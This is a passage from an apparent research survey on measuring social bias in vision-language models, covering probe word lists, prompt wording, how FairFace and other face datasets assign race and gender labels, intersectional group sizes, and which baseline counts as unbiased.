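Janghorbani and de Melo (2023), in *Multi-Modal Bias*, kept the words general and changed the groups. Their benchmark, MMBias, has 250 Flickr pictures for each of 14 groups: five religions, four nationalities, two kinds of disability plus no disability, and two sexual orientations. The probes are 60 positive and 60 negative words from lists used to judge the sentiment of text. Psychologists had also used many of these words in the Implicit Association Test. In CLIP, pictures for Islam were closer to the negative words than pictures for Christianity were, with a WEAT effect size of 1.72 out of a possible 2.

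Some words in these lists describe the groups themselves. The three words closest to the pictures for Christianity were "saint", "saintly" and "blessing", which count as positive, and the two closest to the pictures for physical disability were "paralyzed" and "crippled", which count as negative. Some of the measured positive and negative bias may therefore come from CLIP matching words to what the pictures show. That does not explain why "terrorist" was the closest word to the pictures for Arabs, or why "greed" was among the closest for Mexicans.

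*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified the group in the prompt instead of the image. The researchers showed chat models the same image twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt naming one of nine kinds of disability, and compared the answers.

*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) divides work into emotional, cognitive, domestic, technical, professional and physical labour. This could improve on So-B-IT, whose single occupation category includes both "maid" and "physicist". The abstract mentions 150 statements, but the paper's table lists 200 occupations, about 33 for each kind of labour, and 120 everyday activities.

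Their results by category are not usable. Five of the six averages lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals. Domestic labour, for instance, averages 1.180, with an interval from 0.097 to 0.080. The averages also link domestic labour to men and technical labour to women, but the most strongly gendered single statements link "caregiver" to women and "engineer" to men.

### Does the choice of words change which model looks biased?

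Al Sahili and colleagues tested the same six models with crime labels and with the agency and communion words from Hausladen and colleagues. The table shows gender skew on FairFace, calculated as in the earlier debiasing table. Crime labels are rarer than the others, which tends to inflate their skew, so it is better to compare the models' ranking within a column than the numbers across columns.

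| Model, encoder and training pairs | Crime | Communion | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, 400 million | 1.19 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| CLIP L/14, 400 million | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| OpenCLIP B/32, 400 million | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| OpenCLIP B/32, 2 billion | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| OpenCLIP L/14, 400 million | 2.18 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP L/14, 2 billion | 2.65 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

The least skewed model is different for each set of words, but the two large OpenCLIP models are the most skewed in all three columns. On PATA, which has photographs with backgrounds, the most skewed models also vary with the set of words. The large OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million pairs had the highest gender skew of the six models for crime (3.10) and the lowest for communion (0.05).

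Results for race on FairFace were more consistent, with one model (OpenCLIP B/32, 2 billion) scoring lowest or tied for lowest on all three sets. A claim that one model is less biased than another should therefore state which words were used to measure the bias.

### Long lists or short ones

A long word list can reveal unexpected links, such as one between "homemaker" and Indian women. The agency and communion words could not have revealed this link because they don't cover crimes, religions or jobs. Long lists also suit contrastive models because users can type anything into an image search.

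The drawback is that an auditor with 400 words and 14 combinations of race and gender has 5,600 counts to look through. If the model retrieved faces at random, the average count would be about seven, but the largest of the 5,600 would be about 18. The "homemaker" result is far above that, but a count of 15 picked from the whole list would be weak evidence of bias.

Taking a short word list from an established theory prevents the auditor from choosing words after seeing which ones produce striking results. Each set also stands for one concept, so its average is easier to interpret, and different teams can compare their findings. Ghate and colleagues ran 26 established association tests on their 131 models for this kind of comparison. But a short list can still be poorly chosen. In *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) audited CLIP with sets of five words, some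 of which they drew at random from an earlier list. A different draw might have changed the result, and one of their five "masculine" adjectives was "boyish", which refers directly to gender.

Long and short word lists are best at different stages of an audit. An auditor can search for bias with a long list, then test the few most lopsided words on new photographs, where the same words are unlikely to look lopsided again by chance. Hamidieh and colleagues did only the search.

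### Small changes in wording

Templates, the sentences around the probe words, can also affect the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates of several bias tests for language models without changing their meaning. The resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% fall to a 162% rise. As described earlier, Berg and colleagues found that small changes in captions could reverse the direction of CLIP's score on one test.

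Many auditors now average over several templates. Hausladen and colleagues used four, including "a photo of a friendly person" and "this is a friendly person", and *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) used six. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one template, but it hides how much results vary between templates unless the auditor reports the spread. So-B-IT has one template for each type of word, so its results do not show how much the wording matters.

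Hausladen and colleagues also subtract the match with the same caption without the adjective:

Δ = cos(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

In their test, images of Asian women matched the neutral caption best and images of Black men matched it worst. Without the subtraction, images of Asian women would tend to match both "friendly" and "unfriendly" captions better than images of other groups.

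Recent tests of chat models found less sensitivity to small changes in wording. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tried two paraphrases of each prompt on three tasks. Gaps between groups were broadly stable, with a few large exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-VL on a collection of celebrity photographs. Llama 3.2 often failed to answer in the required form under one paraphrase, so the researchers left it out of that comparison. In Chen and colleagues' paired test, the ranking of the groups hardly changed whether the prompt described the two pictures as one person in two versions, two people edited from the same photograph, or simply two people.

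The order of the answer options can also matter. *StylisticBias* (2026) presents each choice between two descriptions of a person to the model 12 times, in four orders with three random seeds each.

Developers might also train a model to look fair on the exact wording of a published test. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this in two commercial language models that rated places on traits such as the intelligence of their residents. The researchers reworded the questions or changed the rating scale in four ways, and neither model was less biased only under the original wording. GPT-6 Luna rated nearly every place around 5 out of 9.9, which made its bias score almost zero. Yet in all but one of the reworded versions, its slightly lower ratings for intelligence still tended to go to places with higher infant mortality.

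### One person at a time or two

Changing the form of the question has a larger effect than rephrasing it. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted several text-only bias tests into two forms, one where the model judges a single option ("Should the school hire Mary?") and one where it has to choose between Mary and James. They measured bias with a parity gap, which is 0 if the model treats both options alike and 1 or −1 if it always favours the same side.

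On a test built from stereotyped sentences about gender, Llama 3.1 70B had a parity gap of 0.75 when it had to choose and about 0.13 when it judged sentences one by one. All ten models in the main comparison showed more gender bias when forced to choose on nearly every test. The difference disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to give a correct answer.

If the same holds for questions about pictures, it would help explain why Chen and colleagues found strong preferences in their paired, forced-choice test and weaker, less consistent ones when models saw one person at a time. The two tests also correspond to different uses, such as asking a model to pick the better of two job candidates or to recommend a salary for one applicant.

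### Languages other than English

Most of these lists exist only in English. The audit of four multilingual models in ten languages, described earlier, is an exception. Translating a list raises a problem because many languages mark gender in job titles. "Lawyer" in Spanish is *abogado* or *abogada*, depending on gender, so much of a translated occupation list would specify gender, as "actress" and "policeman" do in English.

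Mandal and colleagues varied the language of the image search. They searched Google Images for "man" and "woman" in eight languages, from internet addresses in nine regions, and collected 70 pictures of each gender per region. They reported that CLIP's gender bias was greatest for regions with low scores on an index of gender equality.

Their measure does not support that conclusion. For each gender, it adds the matches with masculine adjectives to the matches with feminine ones, then compares the two genders' totals. So it detects whether one gender's pictures match all ten words better, not whether the masculine words are associated with men. The table shows their figures for two regions.

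| Region | Men: masculine / feminine words | Women: masculine / feminine words | Reported gender difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.00 |
| South Asia | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.10 |

In the North American pictures, men match the masculine words better and women match the feminine ones better. This fits the stereotype, yet the reported difference is zero. In the South Asian pictures, both genders match the masculine words better by the same 0.07, yet the reported difference is tied for the highest of the nine regions. All the probe words were in English, so the study does not show whether a search in Hindi or Arabic would bring up the same stereotypes.

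## How gender and race are assigned to the images

Web photographs rarely include the subject's own statement of gender or race, so most auditors use perceived labels, which record what someone else thought the person looked like. Crowd workers label face collections such as FairFace. VisBias took its labels from picture descriptions, and FOCUS set them when editing the faces. LAION-400M is too large for people to label, so researchers have used other AI models to label it.

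If an audit with perceived labels finds that a model links "nurse" to women, the finding is about people the annotators took to be women, some of whom may identify differently. Annotators also choose from a list of labels, so an audit cannot detect bias against a group that is not on the list.

### How FairFace got its labels

Several of the audits described so far use faces from *FairFace*, which Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built because earlier collections consisted mainly of white faces. Most of its 108,501 images come from YFCC-100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs, and the rest from sources such as Twitter and online newspapers. Kärkkäinen and Joo first labeled 7,125 randomly chosen faces to estimate the racial makeup of each country's photographs. They then adjusted the number of images per country and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough white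 faces.

Kärkkäinen and Joo based their seven racial groups on the US Census Bureau's categories. They added separate groups for Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people because these groups "look clearly distinct". They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. They counted Latino as a race, although many people regard it as an ethnicity, reasoning that annotators can judge it from a face. The only gender options are male and female.

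Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three disagreed, three more workers judged the image, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if the new workers did not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every image where the model's prediction differed from the label.

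This procedure removes some of the faces that are hardest to classify. It also hides disagreement about the remaining faces, since a face that two workers called Latino and one called white usually gets the label Latino.

Mechanical Turk workers assigned all of FairFace's labels, without asking the people in the photographs. FairFace's creators describe the process this way, and both Hamidieh and colleagues and the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) agree. Al Sahili and colleagues mistakenly describe the dataset's racial categories as "self-identified".

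### Is FairFace balanced?

Auditors often choose FairFace because they consider it balanced. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of how models link faces to healthcare jobs, cites the dataset's "balanced nature" as its reason. Hamidieh and colleagues say the dataset has equal numbers across gender and racial groups, so they do not adjust their retrieval counts for group size.

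The number of images differs across groups. The table shows the counts for the training split, which So-B-IT used. These counts come from *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020).

| Group | Women | Men | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7,826 | 8,701 | 19.1% |
| Black | 6,137 | 6,096 | 14.1% |
| East Asian | 6,141 | 6,146 | 14.2% |
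| Indian | 5,909 | 6,410 | 14.2% |
| Latino | 6,715 | 6,652 | 15.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 2,847 | 6,369 | 10.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 5,183 | 5,612 | 12.4% |
| All | 40,758 | 45,986 | 100% |

Eleven of the fourteen combinations of race and gender have between 5,183 and 6,715 images each. White women and white men have more, and Middle Eastern women have less than half the average. A random sample of 100 faces would include about ten white men and three Middle Eastern women. An auditor who expected seven of each could mistake this imbalance for a bias in the model.

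The imbalance hardly affects So-B-IT's main findings. Indian women make up 6.8% of the images, so their majority among the faces for "homemaker" is still as striking. The category scores barely change, because the racial shares in the table have a normalized entropy of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The imbalance matters most for claims that a model seldom retrieves Middle Eastern women.

The smaller validation split has the same problem. The number of images for each combination of race and gender ranges from 396 for Middle Eastern women to 1,122 for white men. Al Sahili and colleagues say each combination contains about 782 images, but that is only the average. The paper's skew scores compare rates within groups, so unequal sizes do not distort them directly.

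FairFace is much less balanced by age. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) counted 25,598 training images of people in their twenties and 842 of people over 70. FairFace is still far more varied than the mostly white collections it was meant to improve on, though Kärkkäinen and Joo wrote that they had reduced the earlier biases but not entirely removed them.

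### PATA and PHASE

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, created PATA because a cropped face does not show what a person is doing. A test on cropped faces cannot show, for example, whether a model mistakes people's water bottles for alcohol mainly in images of one group. PATA has 4,934 images in 24 kinds of scene. Seth and colleagues label only characteristics they consider visible, and give each person one gender and one race. According to *debiaSAE* (2024), the images came from the web and the racial groups are white, Black, Indian, East Asian and Latino.

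PATA therefore cannot be used to test So-B-IT's finding that OpenCLIP links "terrorist" to Middle Eastern men. The difference in groups also complicates Al Sahili and colleagues' comparisons, because their race skew is an average over all pairs of groups, 21 on FairFace and ten on PATA. A model could have different race skews on the two collections even if it treated the five shared groups identically in both.

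*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) introduced PHASE, which adds labels to Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions. A detection program found the people in the images, and up to three annotators labeled each person. PHASE includes both the majority label and the individual answers, so an auditor can check whether a result depends on people the annotators disagreed about. After a manual check, 4,614 validation images and 14,275 training images remained.

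PHASE records skin tone, gender, ethnicity and age, and its creators did not balance the groups. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare 29 CLIP models. Everyday photographs often show several people, so the study kept only images in which everyone belonged to the same group on the attribute being tested. Gender bias varied greatly with the type of photograph. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures containing guitars.

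### Skin tone instead of race

Some researchers label skin tone instead of race, often on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from very light to very dark. Hazirbas and colleagues, for instance, compared people by skin tone in their test of harmful labels.

Kärkkäinen and Joo argue against using skin colour as a stand-in for race because it changes with lighting, it varies widely among people of the same race, and race involves more than one dimension. In their own images, skin colour could not separate East Asian faces from white ones. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a face collection with ethnicity labels, illustrates the effect of lighting with two photographs of Barack Obama in which his skin tone looks different.

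Krishnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Muthukumar that supports the third. Muthukumar altered only the skin tone in portraits of politicians and found that this had little effect on how a program classified their gender. Such programs make more mistakes on Black women, and the experiment suggests that skin tone alone is not the reason. It does not show whether skin tone affects links to words such as "criminal".

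Skin tone is therefore a poor substitute for race, but it can be worth measuring for its own sake. A model that treats people with darker skin worse is biased, whatever their race.

### Asking people who they are

Unlike FairFace, Sony's FHIBE uses people's own descriptions of themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who were paid to submit photographs and descriptions of themselves. Participants gave their pronouns (six categories) instead of a gender, and their ancestry (20 subregions of the world) instead of a race. The dataset also records each person's Fitzpatrick skin type.

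All participants consented to the use of their images for testing AI and can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Xiang and colleagues note that many creators of image collections wrongly assume a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a photograph, also settles questions of privacy. FairFace uses Creative Commons images from Flickr.

About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, 41% from Asia and Oceania, and 4% from Europe, so people of different ancestry may also differ in their surroundings and cameras. The cropped version reduces this problem. Each participant who submitted pictures appears in about six, so the 10,318 images provide less evidence than images of 10,318 different people would. Sony tries to replace the images of people who withdraw, so auditors need to record which version of the dataset they used.

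### One Asian group or two

Suppose the groups in a collection are equally large and a model's top 100 faces for "pianist" include 28 East Asians, 2 Southeast Asians and 14 people from each of FairFace's other five groups. If the auditor treats the two Asian groups separately, East Asians have almost twice their proportional share of 14.3, and Southeast Asians hardly appear. MaxSkew, the natural logarithm of the largest ratio of a group's count to its proportional share, is ln(28 / 14.3) = 0.67.

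If the auditor merges them, the combined group has 30 faces and a fair share of 28.6, so MaxSkew falls to 0.05 and barely reflects the bias. But if the auditor expects each of the six remaining groups to make up a sixth of the faces, the combined group seems heavily over-represented and MaxSkew is 0.59, even though the model and its ranking are the same in all three cases.

In Agarwal and colleagues' test, CLIP gave crime labels to 4.4% of Southeast Asian faces and 1.3% of East Asian faces. Merging the two into a single Asian group would have given a rate of about 2.8% and hidden the threefold difference.

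Splitting a racial group into smaller ones, however, makes the labels less reliable. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on FairFace and compared its predictions with crowd workers' labels on three new sets of photographs. The model matched the workers for 88% of Asian faces when East Asian and Southeast Asian counted as one group, but for 76% of East Asian and 38% of Southeast Asian faces when they were separate.

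### How consistently people and datasets apply racial categories

The same test casts doubt on the decision to treat Latino as a race that annotators can recognise from a face. The model matched the workers' labels for 93% of white faces but only 25% of Latino ones. The model may have been poor at the task, but research on people raises the same doubt. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, cite studies in which observers agreed less about faces that were neither Black nor white. They also cite evidence that people's own identity affects how they classify others, as do clues such as education, which clothes can suggest.

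Gender labels are more predictable than race labels. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaliGemma to reproduce FairFace's labels. The trained model got 95.8% of the gender labels and 81.1% of the race labels right.

Khan and Fu tested whether different face datasets apply racial categories consistently. They trained one classifier on each of four datasets, including FairFace, and used all four to classify the same faces as Black, white, Asian or South Asian. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. Average agreement was 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white. It was lowest, at 0.44, for the faces labeled white in FairFace.

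Khan and Fu tested whether the classifiers disagreed only because each had seen too few faces. They split each collection into three parts and trained a classifier on each. Classifiers trained on parts of the same collection generally agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different whole collections did, despite having a third of the data. This suggests that the collections follow different rules for who belongs to which race.

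They also gathered photographs of eight ethnic groups, two for each broad region, and measured how well the four original classifiers agreed.

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

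Khan and Fu conclude that the categories partly reflect stereotypes. Koreans and Icelanders fit the typical image of an Asian or white person, while Filipinos and Sardinians fit it less well. Each group had 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain. The raters were classifiers, which can make mistakes that people would not. But the gaps are large and appear in every region.

The group labeled "white" in one collection is not quite the same as the group labeled "white" in another. If a model's racial bias differs between two collections, part of the difference may come from the labels.

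### Should auditors use perceived labels?

The main argument for perceived labels is that a model's only information about a person is the picture. If a search system ranks a man highly for "terrorist" because he looks Middle Eastern, he may be harmed whether or not he is Middle Eastern. Khan and Fu, who are critical of racial categories, report a similar argument by Hanna and colleagues that researchers cannot ignore race, because the race others perceive a person to be affects that person's life.

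Xiang and colleagues object that guessing race and gender from pictures can entrench stereotypes, harm people whom annotators misjudge and make results less valid. Hamidieh and colleagues concede part of this about their own audit, describing FairFace's labels as "already the product of human biases and stereotyping".

Gender labels based on stereotypes can exaggerate a model's measured bias. Suppose a model scores the match between "nurse" and a face at 0.27 if the hair is long and 0.23 if it is short, and nothing else about the face affects the score. If 80% of women and 10% of men have long hair, women average 0.262 and men 0.234, a gap of 0.028. If annotators label everyone with long hair female and everyone else male, the gap rises to 0.04. The labels overstate the model's bias between women and men because the annotators and the model rely on the same cue.

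Random mistakes have the opposite effect. If annotators mislabel 5% of women and 5% of men regardless of how they look, each group's average moves towards the other's and the gap between them shrinks by 10%. An auditor who has only perceived labels cannot tell which effect is larger.

The other objection is that some people have no suitable label. FairFace and PATA have no nonbinary label, and both assign each person a single race. Hamidieh and colleagues cite a study by Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, who found that CLIP tends to give multiracial people the label of a minority or disadvantaged group. An audit that uses FairFace's labels could not detect this, because it has no multiracial group to compare with the others.

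The right kind of label depends on the audit. Perceived labels suit questions about how a model responds to appearance, as long as the auditor does not present the results as facts about how people identify. Self-reported labels are necessary for claims about the people who belong to a group, including those who do not look the way annotators expect. An auditor with both kinds of label for the same photographs could measure how much the choice affects the results.

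### Why intersectional groups are small

So-B-IT's finding about Indian women and "homemaker" shows why auditors combine attributes. But each additional attribute multiplies the number of groups without adding images. FairFace's training split has 86,744 images, or about 6,200 for each of the 14 combinations of race and gender. Including its nine age groups makes 126 combinations, with an average of 688 images each. Krug and Stober found that the largest group, white women in their twenties, has 2,972 images and the smallest, Middle Eastern women over 70, has 22.

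The table shows how the approximate 95% margin of error for So-B-IT's association score, C-ASC, depends on group size. The margins are calculated assuming that the images are independent and that scores vary as much within the group as in the whole collection.

| Group | Images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Black people in FairFace | 12,233 | ±0.02 |
| Middle Eastern women in FairFace | 2,847 | ±0.04 |
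| Average FairFace group by race, gender and age | 688 | ±0.07 |
| Middle Eastern women over 70 in FairFace | 22 | ±0.42 |
| Median FHIBE group by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone | 9 | ±0.65 |

OpenCLIP's score for "felon" and Black faces was 0.37. Chance could plausibly produce that score with 22 faces, but not with 12,233. The last row understates the problem, because several of the nine images may show the same person. FHIBE has 1,234 groups of this kind, and some have only one image.

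Retrieval counts are even less informative for small groups. A random draw of 100 faces from FairFace's training split would include 0.03 Middle Eastern women over 70 on average, so their absence from the top 100 results doesn't show whether the model retrieves them too rarely.

Krug and Stober limited every group to 640 images, which keeps large groups from dominating but doesn't enlarge small ones. The audit of healthcare jobs merged FairFace's nine age groups into three, which put people aged 20 and 49 in the same group. Generated or edited pictures can supply equal numbers for every combination, but they have the drawbacks described earlier.

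## What result would count as no bias

After counting the retrieved faces, an auditor still has to decide what an unbiased model would have retrieved. Hamidieh and colleagues infer that a model has no social bias for a word if the top 100 faces for that word are spread evenly over the groups. Other auditors compare the result with the image pool, with the real workforce, or with the model's answers about other people, so a result can pass one test and fail another.

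### Equal shares, pool shares and real shares

Equal shares make most sense when nothing in the query or the pictures favours one group. For example, the query "a photo of a nurse" does not mention gender, and a cropped face does not show a person's job. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) adds that a gender-neutral caption has no correct ranking of images, so an auditor cannot measure accuracy, only whether each group has the same chance of being retrieved. Equal shares are also the safer target if results that copy today's workforce help to preserve it. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) describes a 2015 University of Washington study in which skewed image results shifted users' perceptions by about 7%, at least in the short term.

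The argument for pool shares, the proportions of women and men in the collection, is that a search that ignored gender would roughly reproduce them. If 30% of the pictures show women, a search has to favour women to return 50%. However, this baseline doesn't detect imbalance in the collection itself. A picture library with hardly any women doctors would count as unbiased as long as women were equally rare in its search results for doctors.

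Using each group's real share of the workforce as the standard suits a user who wants to know what a profession looks like. Someone who searched for nurses and saw 50% men would get a false impression of who does the job. But the makeup of the workforce may itself be a product of discrimination, and it varies between countries and over time.

### Eighty women among 100 nurses

Suppose a model retrieves 100 faces for "nurse" and 80 are women. The normalized entropy is 0.72. This metric measures distance only from equal shares, whereas MaxSkew lets the auditor choose the expected shares. One possible baseline is the share of women among registered nurses in the United States, which was 87.3% in 2025 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

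| Baseline | Women expected | Over-represented group | MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | Women | 0.47 |
| Shares in FairFace's training split | 47 | Women | 0.53 |
| US registered nurses, 2025 | 87 | Men | 0.45 |

The skew is about the same size in all three rows, but in the last row it favours men, who have 20 places instead of about 13. The direction depends on the baseline because the model retrieved 80 women, which is between the baselines of 50 and 87. All three baselines would give the same direction if the model had retrieved 95 women, which would be too many, or 40, which would be too few.

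Workforce figures are harder to apply to race. White people make up 70.6% of registered nurses in the same statistics, largely because they are the majority of American workers. FairFace has similar numbers of most racial groups, so a model that copied each group's real rate of nursing would retrieve far fewer than 71 white faces. The categories also differ. The Bureau's "Asian" group includes people whom FairFace labels Indian, East Asian or Southeast Asian. Hispanic people can be of any race in the Bureau's figures, so the percentages for registered nurses add up to 107.

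Even a model that accurately encoded the proportion of nurses who are women would not necessarily retrieve 87 women. If it ranked faces by the probability that the person is a nurse, and gender were the only information it could use, every woman would rank above every man and all 100 faces would be female. To match the workforce, a search system would have to be designed to mix women and men in the results.

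### Image search and the workforce

The University of Washington study, by Matthew Kay and colleagues, compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. Its main finding, as summarized in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021), was that the results tended to exaggerate the imbalance in occupations seen as male- or female-dominated. According to *Fairness in Image Search*, women appeared in 11% of the top 100 pictures for "CEO" but made up 27% of American CEOs. They appeared in 25% of the pictures for authors but made up 56% of authors. Both image shares are also below 50%, so for these two occupations, using equal shares as the baseline instead would change the size of the bias but not its direction.

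A workforce baseline can also go out of date. Women made up 66.8% of writers and authors in the 2025 statistics. If a search engine still showed 25% women for authors, its measured bias would have grown even though its results had not changed.

Some researchers report both comparisons, which shows readers whether a conclusion depends on the baseline. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compared pictures of four professions on Twitter, Wikipedia, Shutterstock and the New York Times website against both labour statistics and equal representation.

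*Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) uses workforce figures to determine which gender is the minority in each of 96 occupations, then counts how many of the top 100 Google pictures for that occupation show that gender. Suppose 10% of the pictures of engineers and 90% of the pictures of nurses show women. The average share of women is 50%, which looks balanced, but only 10% of the pictures for each occupation show its minority gender. This method separates occupations by gender but not by race, because white workers outnumbered Black workers in all 96.

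### VisoGender

Hall and colleagues built VisoGender from 690 pictures of people in 23 occupations and labeled each person's apparent gender themselves. In the retrieval test, the model ranks 20 pictures of one occupation against a caption such as "the doctor and their patient". By design, the professional looks masculine in half the pictures and feminine in the other half, so retrieving equal shares of each would also match their shares in the pool.

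The score, Bias@K, is the number of men minus the number of women among the top K pictures, divided by K. Averaged over the occupations, Bias@10 ranged from 0.00 to 0.16 in six contrastive models. CLIP scored highest, with an average of 5.8 men and 4.2 women in the top ten. Random shuffling would rarely produce an average that high over 23 occupations, so CLIP probably does tend to rank men above women.

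The differences between occupations, however, are close to what random ranking would produce. Bias@10 would then have a standard deviation of about 0.23 across occupations, and the six models' standard deviations were 0.22 to 0.26. The average MaxSkew would be 0.15, and the models scored 0.16 to 0.20. Twenty pictures per occupation are too few to show which jobs a model links to men.

This helps explain why the comparison with the workforce was inconclusive. Hall and colleagues tested whether the models favoured men more in occupations that employ more men, rather than using US labour statistics as a baseline. They found a slight correlation in that direction in CLIP and two versions of OpenCLIP, but it was not statistically significant.

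VisoGender's other test has a correct answer, so an unbiased model can be defined as one that is equally accurate for women and men. The model sees a picture and must choose between "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". In pictures of two people, CLIP's accuracy was 27 percentage points higher for women than for men. A model that chooses "her" too often would produce this gap, because it would be right about most women and wrong about many men. CLIP retrieved more men in the retrieval test, so which gender it favours depends on the definition of bias.

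Hall and colleagues also tested BLIP-2, which writes captions. In the main text, they report that its accuracy gap follows the gender makeup of the workforce, with better results for men in occupations with fewer women, such as engineering. But in the appendix, they correlate accuracy with men's share of each occupation separately for each pairing of professional and participant, and describe the correlations as not significant. The strongest was −0.53, for women professionals pictured with men. With 23 occupations, a single correlation of that size would normally count as significant, but it was the strongest of eight, and each accuracy figure comes from only five pictures.

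### Identical answers and independence from the user

An auditor who changes only the face in a photograph can count identical answers as no bias, without needing population data. If two pictures show the same scrubs in the same hospital, the share of nurses who are women is irrelevant because the pictures already show the job. Chat models often vary their answers at random, so the auditor has to compare answers over many pictures or repeated runs, as Chen and colleagues did with FOCUS.

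Requiring identical answers for every group can be controversial when the groups really differ. American women earn less than men on average, so a model that estimates a lower income for a woman than for a man in the same job may be making a better guess, even though this standard counts it as biased. The standard is easier to defend when the model recommends a salary, since a lower recommendation would help perpetuate the gap. Auditors should therefore distinguish between questions that ask for an estimate and those that ask for a decision.

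When the photograph shows the user, Hirota and colleagues expect the output to be statistically independent of the user's group, a standard a model can meet by ignoring the photograph. They base this standard on counterfactual fairness, which counts a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and nothing else changed.

The test is less strict than the principle because it compares photographs of different people, not two versions of the same person. It can show that stories for women differ on average from stories for men, but not that a particular user would have received a different story had their gender been different. Differences in individual users' stories could also cancel out in the average.

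### "Hindu", "Buddhist" and "terrorist"

Most of the world's Hindus live in India, and most Buddhists live in East and Southeast Asia. If a model retrieved equal numbers of faces from FairFace's seven racial groups for "Hindu", only about 14 of the 100 faces would be Indian. The model would pass So-B-IT's test because it had not learned, or did not use, the fact that most Hindus live in India.

Suppose a model retrieves 90 Indian faces for "Hindu" and 90 Middle Eastern faces for "terrorist", with the other ten faces for each word spread over the remaining groups. The normalized entropy is 0.26 for both words, even though the first result largely reflects where Hindus live and the second is a slur on millions of people.

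A supporter of equal shares could reply that population facts do not justify guesses about individuals. Many Indians are not Hindu, and such a model would make it hard to find a Hindu who looks white or Black. This is a good reason not to infer anyone's religion from a face. But it does not make equal shares the right expectation for the word "Hindu", and a model that produced equal shares would be no better at identifying individual Hindus.

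Comparing a model's results with population figures can also reveal a stereotype. Most Muslims live outside the Middle East, with especially large numbers in Indonesia, Pakistan and India. A model that retrieved almost only Middle Eastern faces for "Muslim" would count as biased whether the standard was population shares or equal shares.

For "terrorist", neither standard is satisfactory. Any count of terrorists by race would depend on the country, the period and who decides what counts as terrorism. Terrorists are also so rare in every group that the label would be wrong for nearly everyone who received it. With equal shares, the model would match about 14 faces from each group to the word, but almost certainly all 100 people would be innocent. Ideally, the caption would match no face well, but top-k retrieval cannot show this. Equal shares are still useful for checking whether one group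 is harmed more than the others.

No single baseline suits every word category. Results for occupations are best compared with both equal shares across groups and each group's share of the workforce, and results for names of religions with the makeup of the population. For insults and accusations, the auditor needs to know how often the model applies them as well as to whom.

This weakens So-B-IT's finding that religion is among the worst categories for racial bias. So-B-IT uses equal shares as the baseline for the whole category, even though it mixes names of faiths with hostile judgments. In OpenCLIP, the highest-scoring religion words, "jewish" and "buddhist", name faiths, so the category's low entropy may largely reflect which religions are common among which peoples. But hostile words may have scored almost as high, so this does not rule out prejudice in the model.

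### How often a model applies a harmful label

A model that labeled every face "criminal" would show no disparity between groups. Requiring identical answers, or answers independent of the user's group, has the same limitation, since a model can be equally harmful to everyone. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore report both skew and a harm rate, which is the share of all images, regardless of group, whose best-matching label is harmful.

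The two measures can move in opposite directions. On FairFace, Bias Prompts cut the smaller CLIP model's gender skew for crime labels from 1.19 to 0.11, but the share of portraits with a crime label rose from 8% to 28%. If the portraits were half women and half men, the rate would have risen for both genders, from about 5% to 27% for the less affected gender and from about 11% to 30% for the other.

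The unaltered model showed the same problem with the communion words. Its gender skew was only 0.04, but 62% of portraits received a negative word, such as "dishonest" or "unfriendly".

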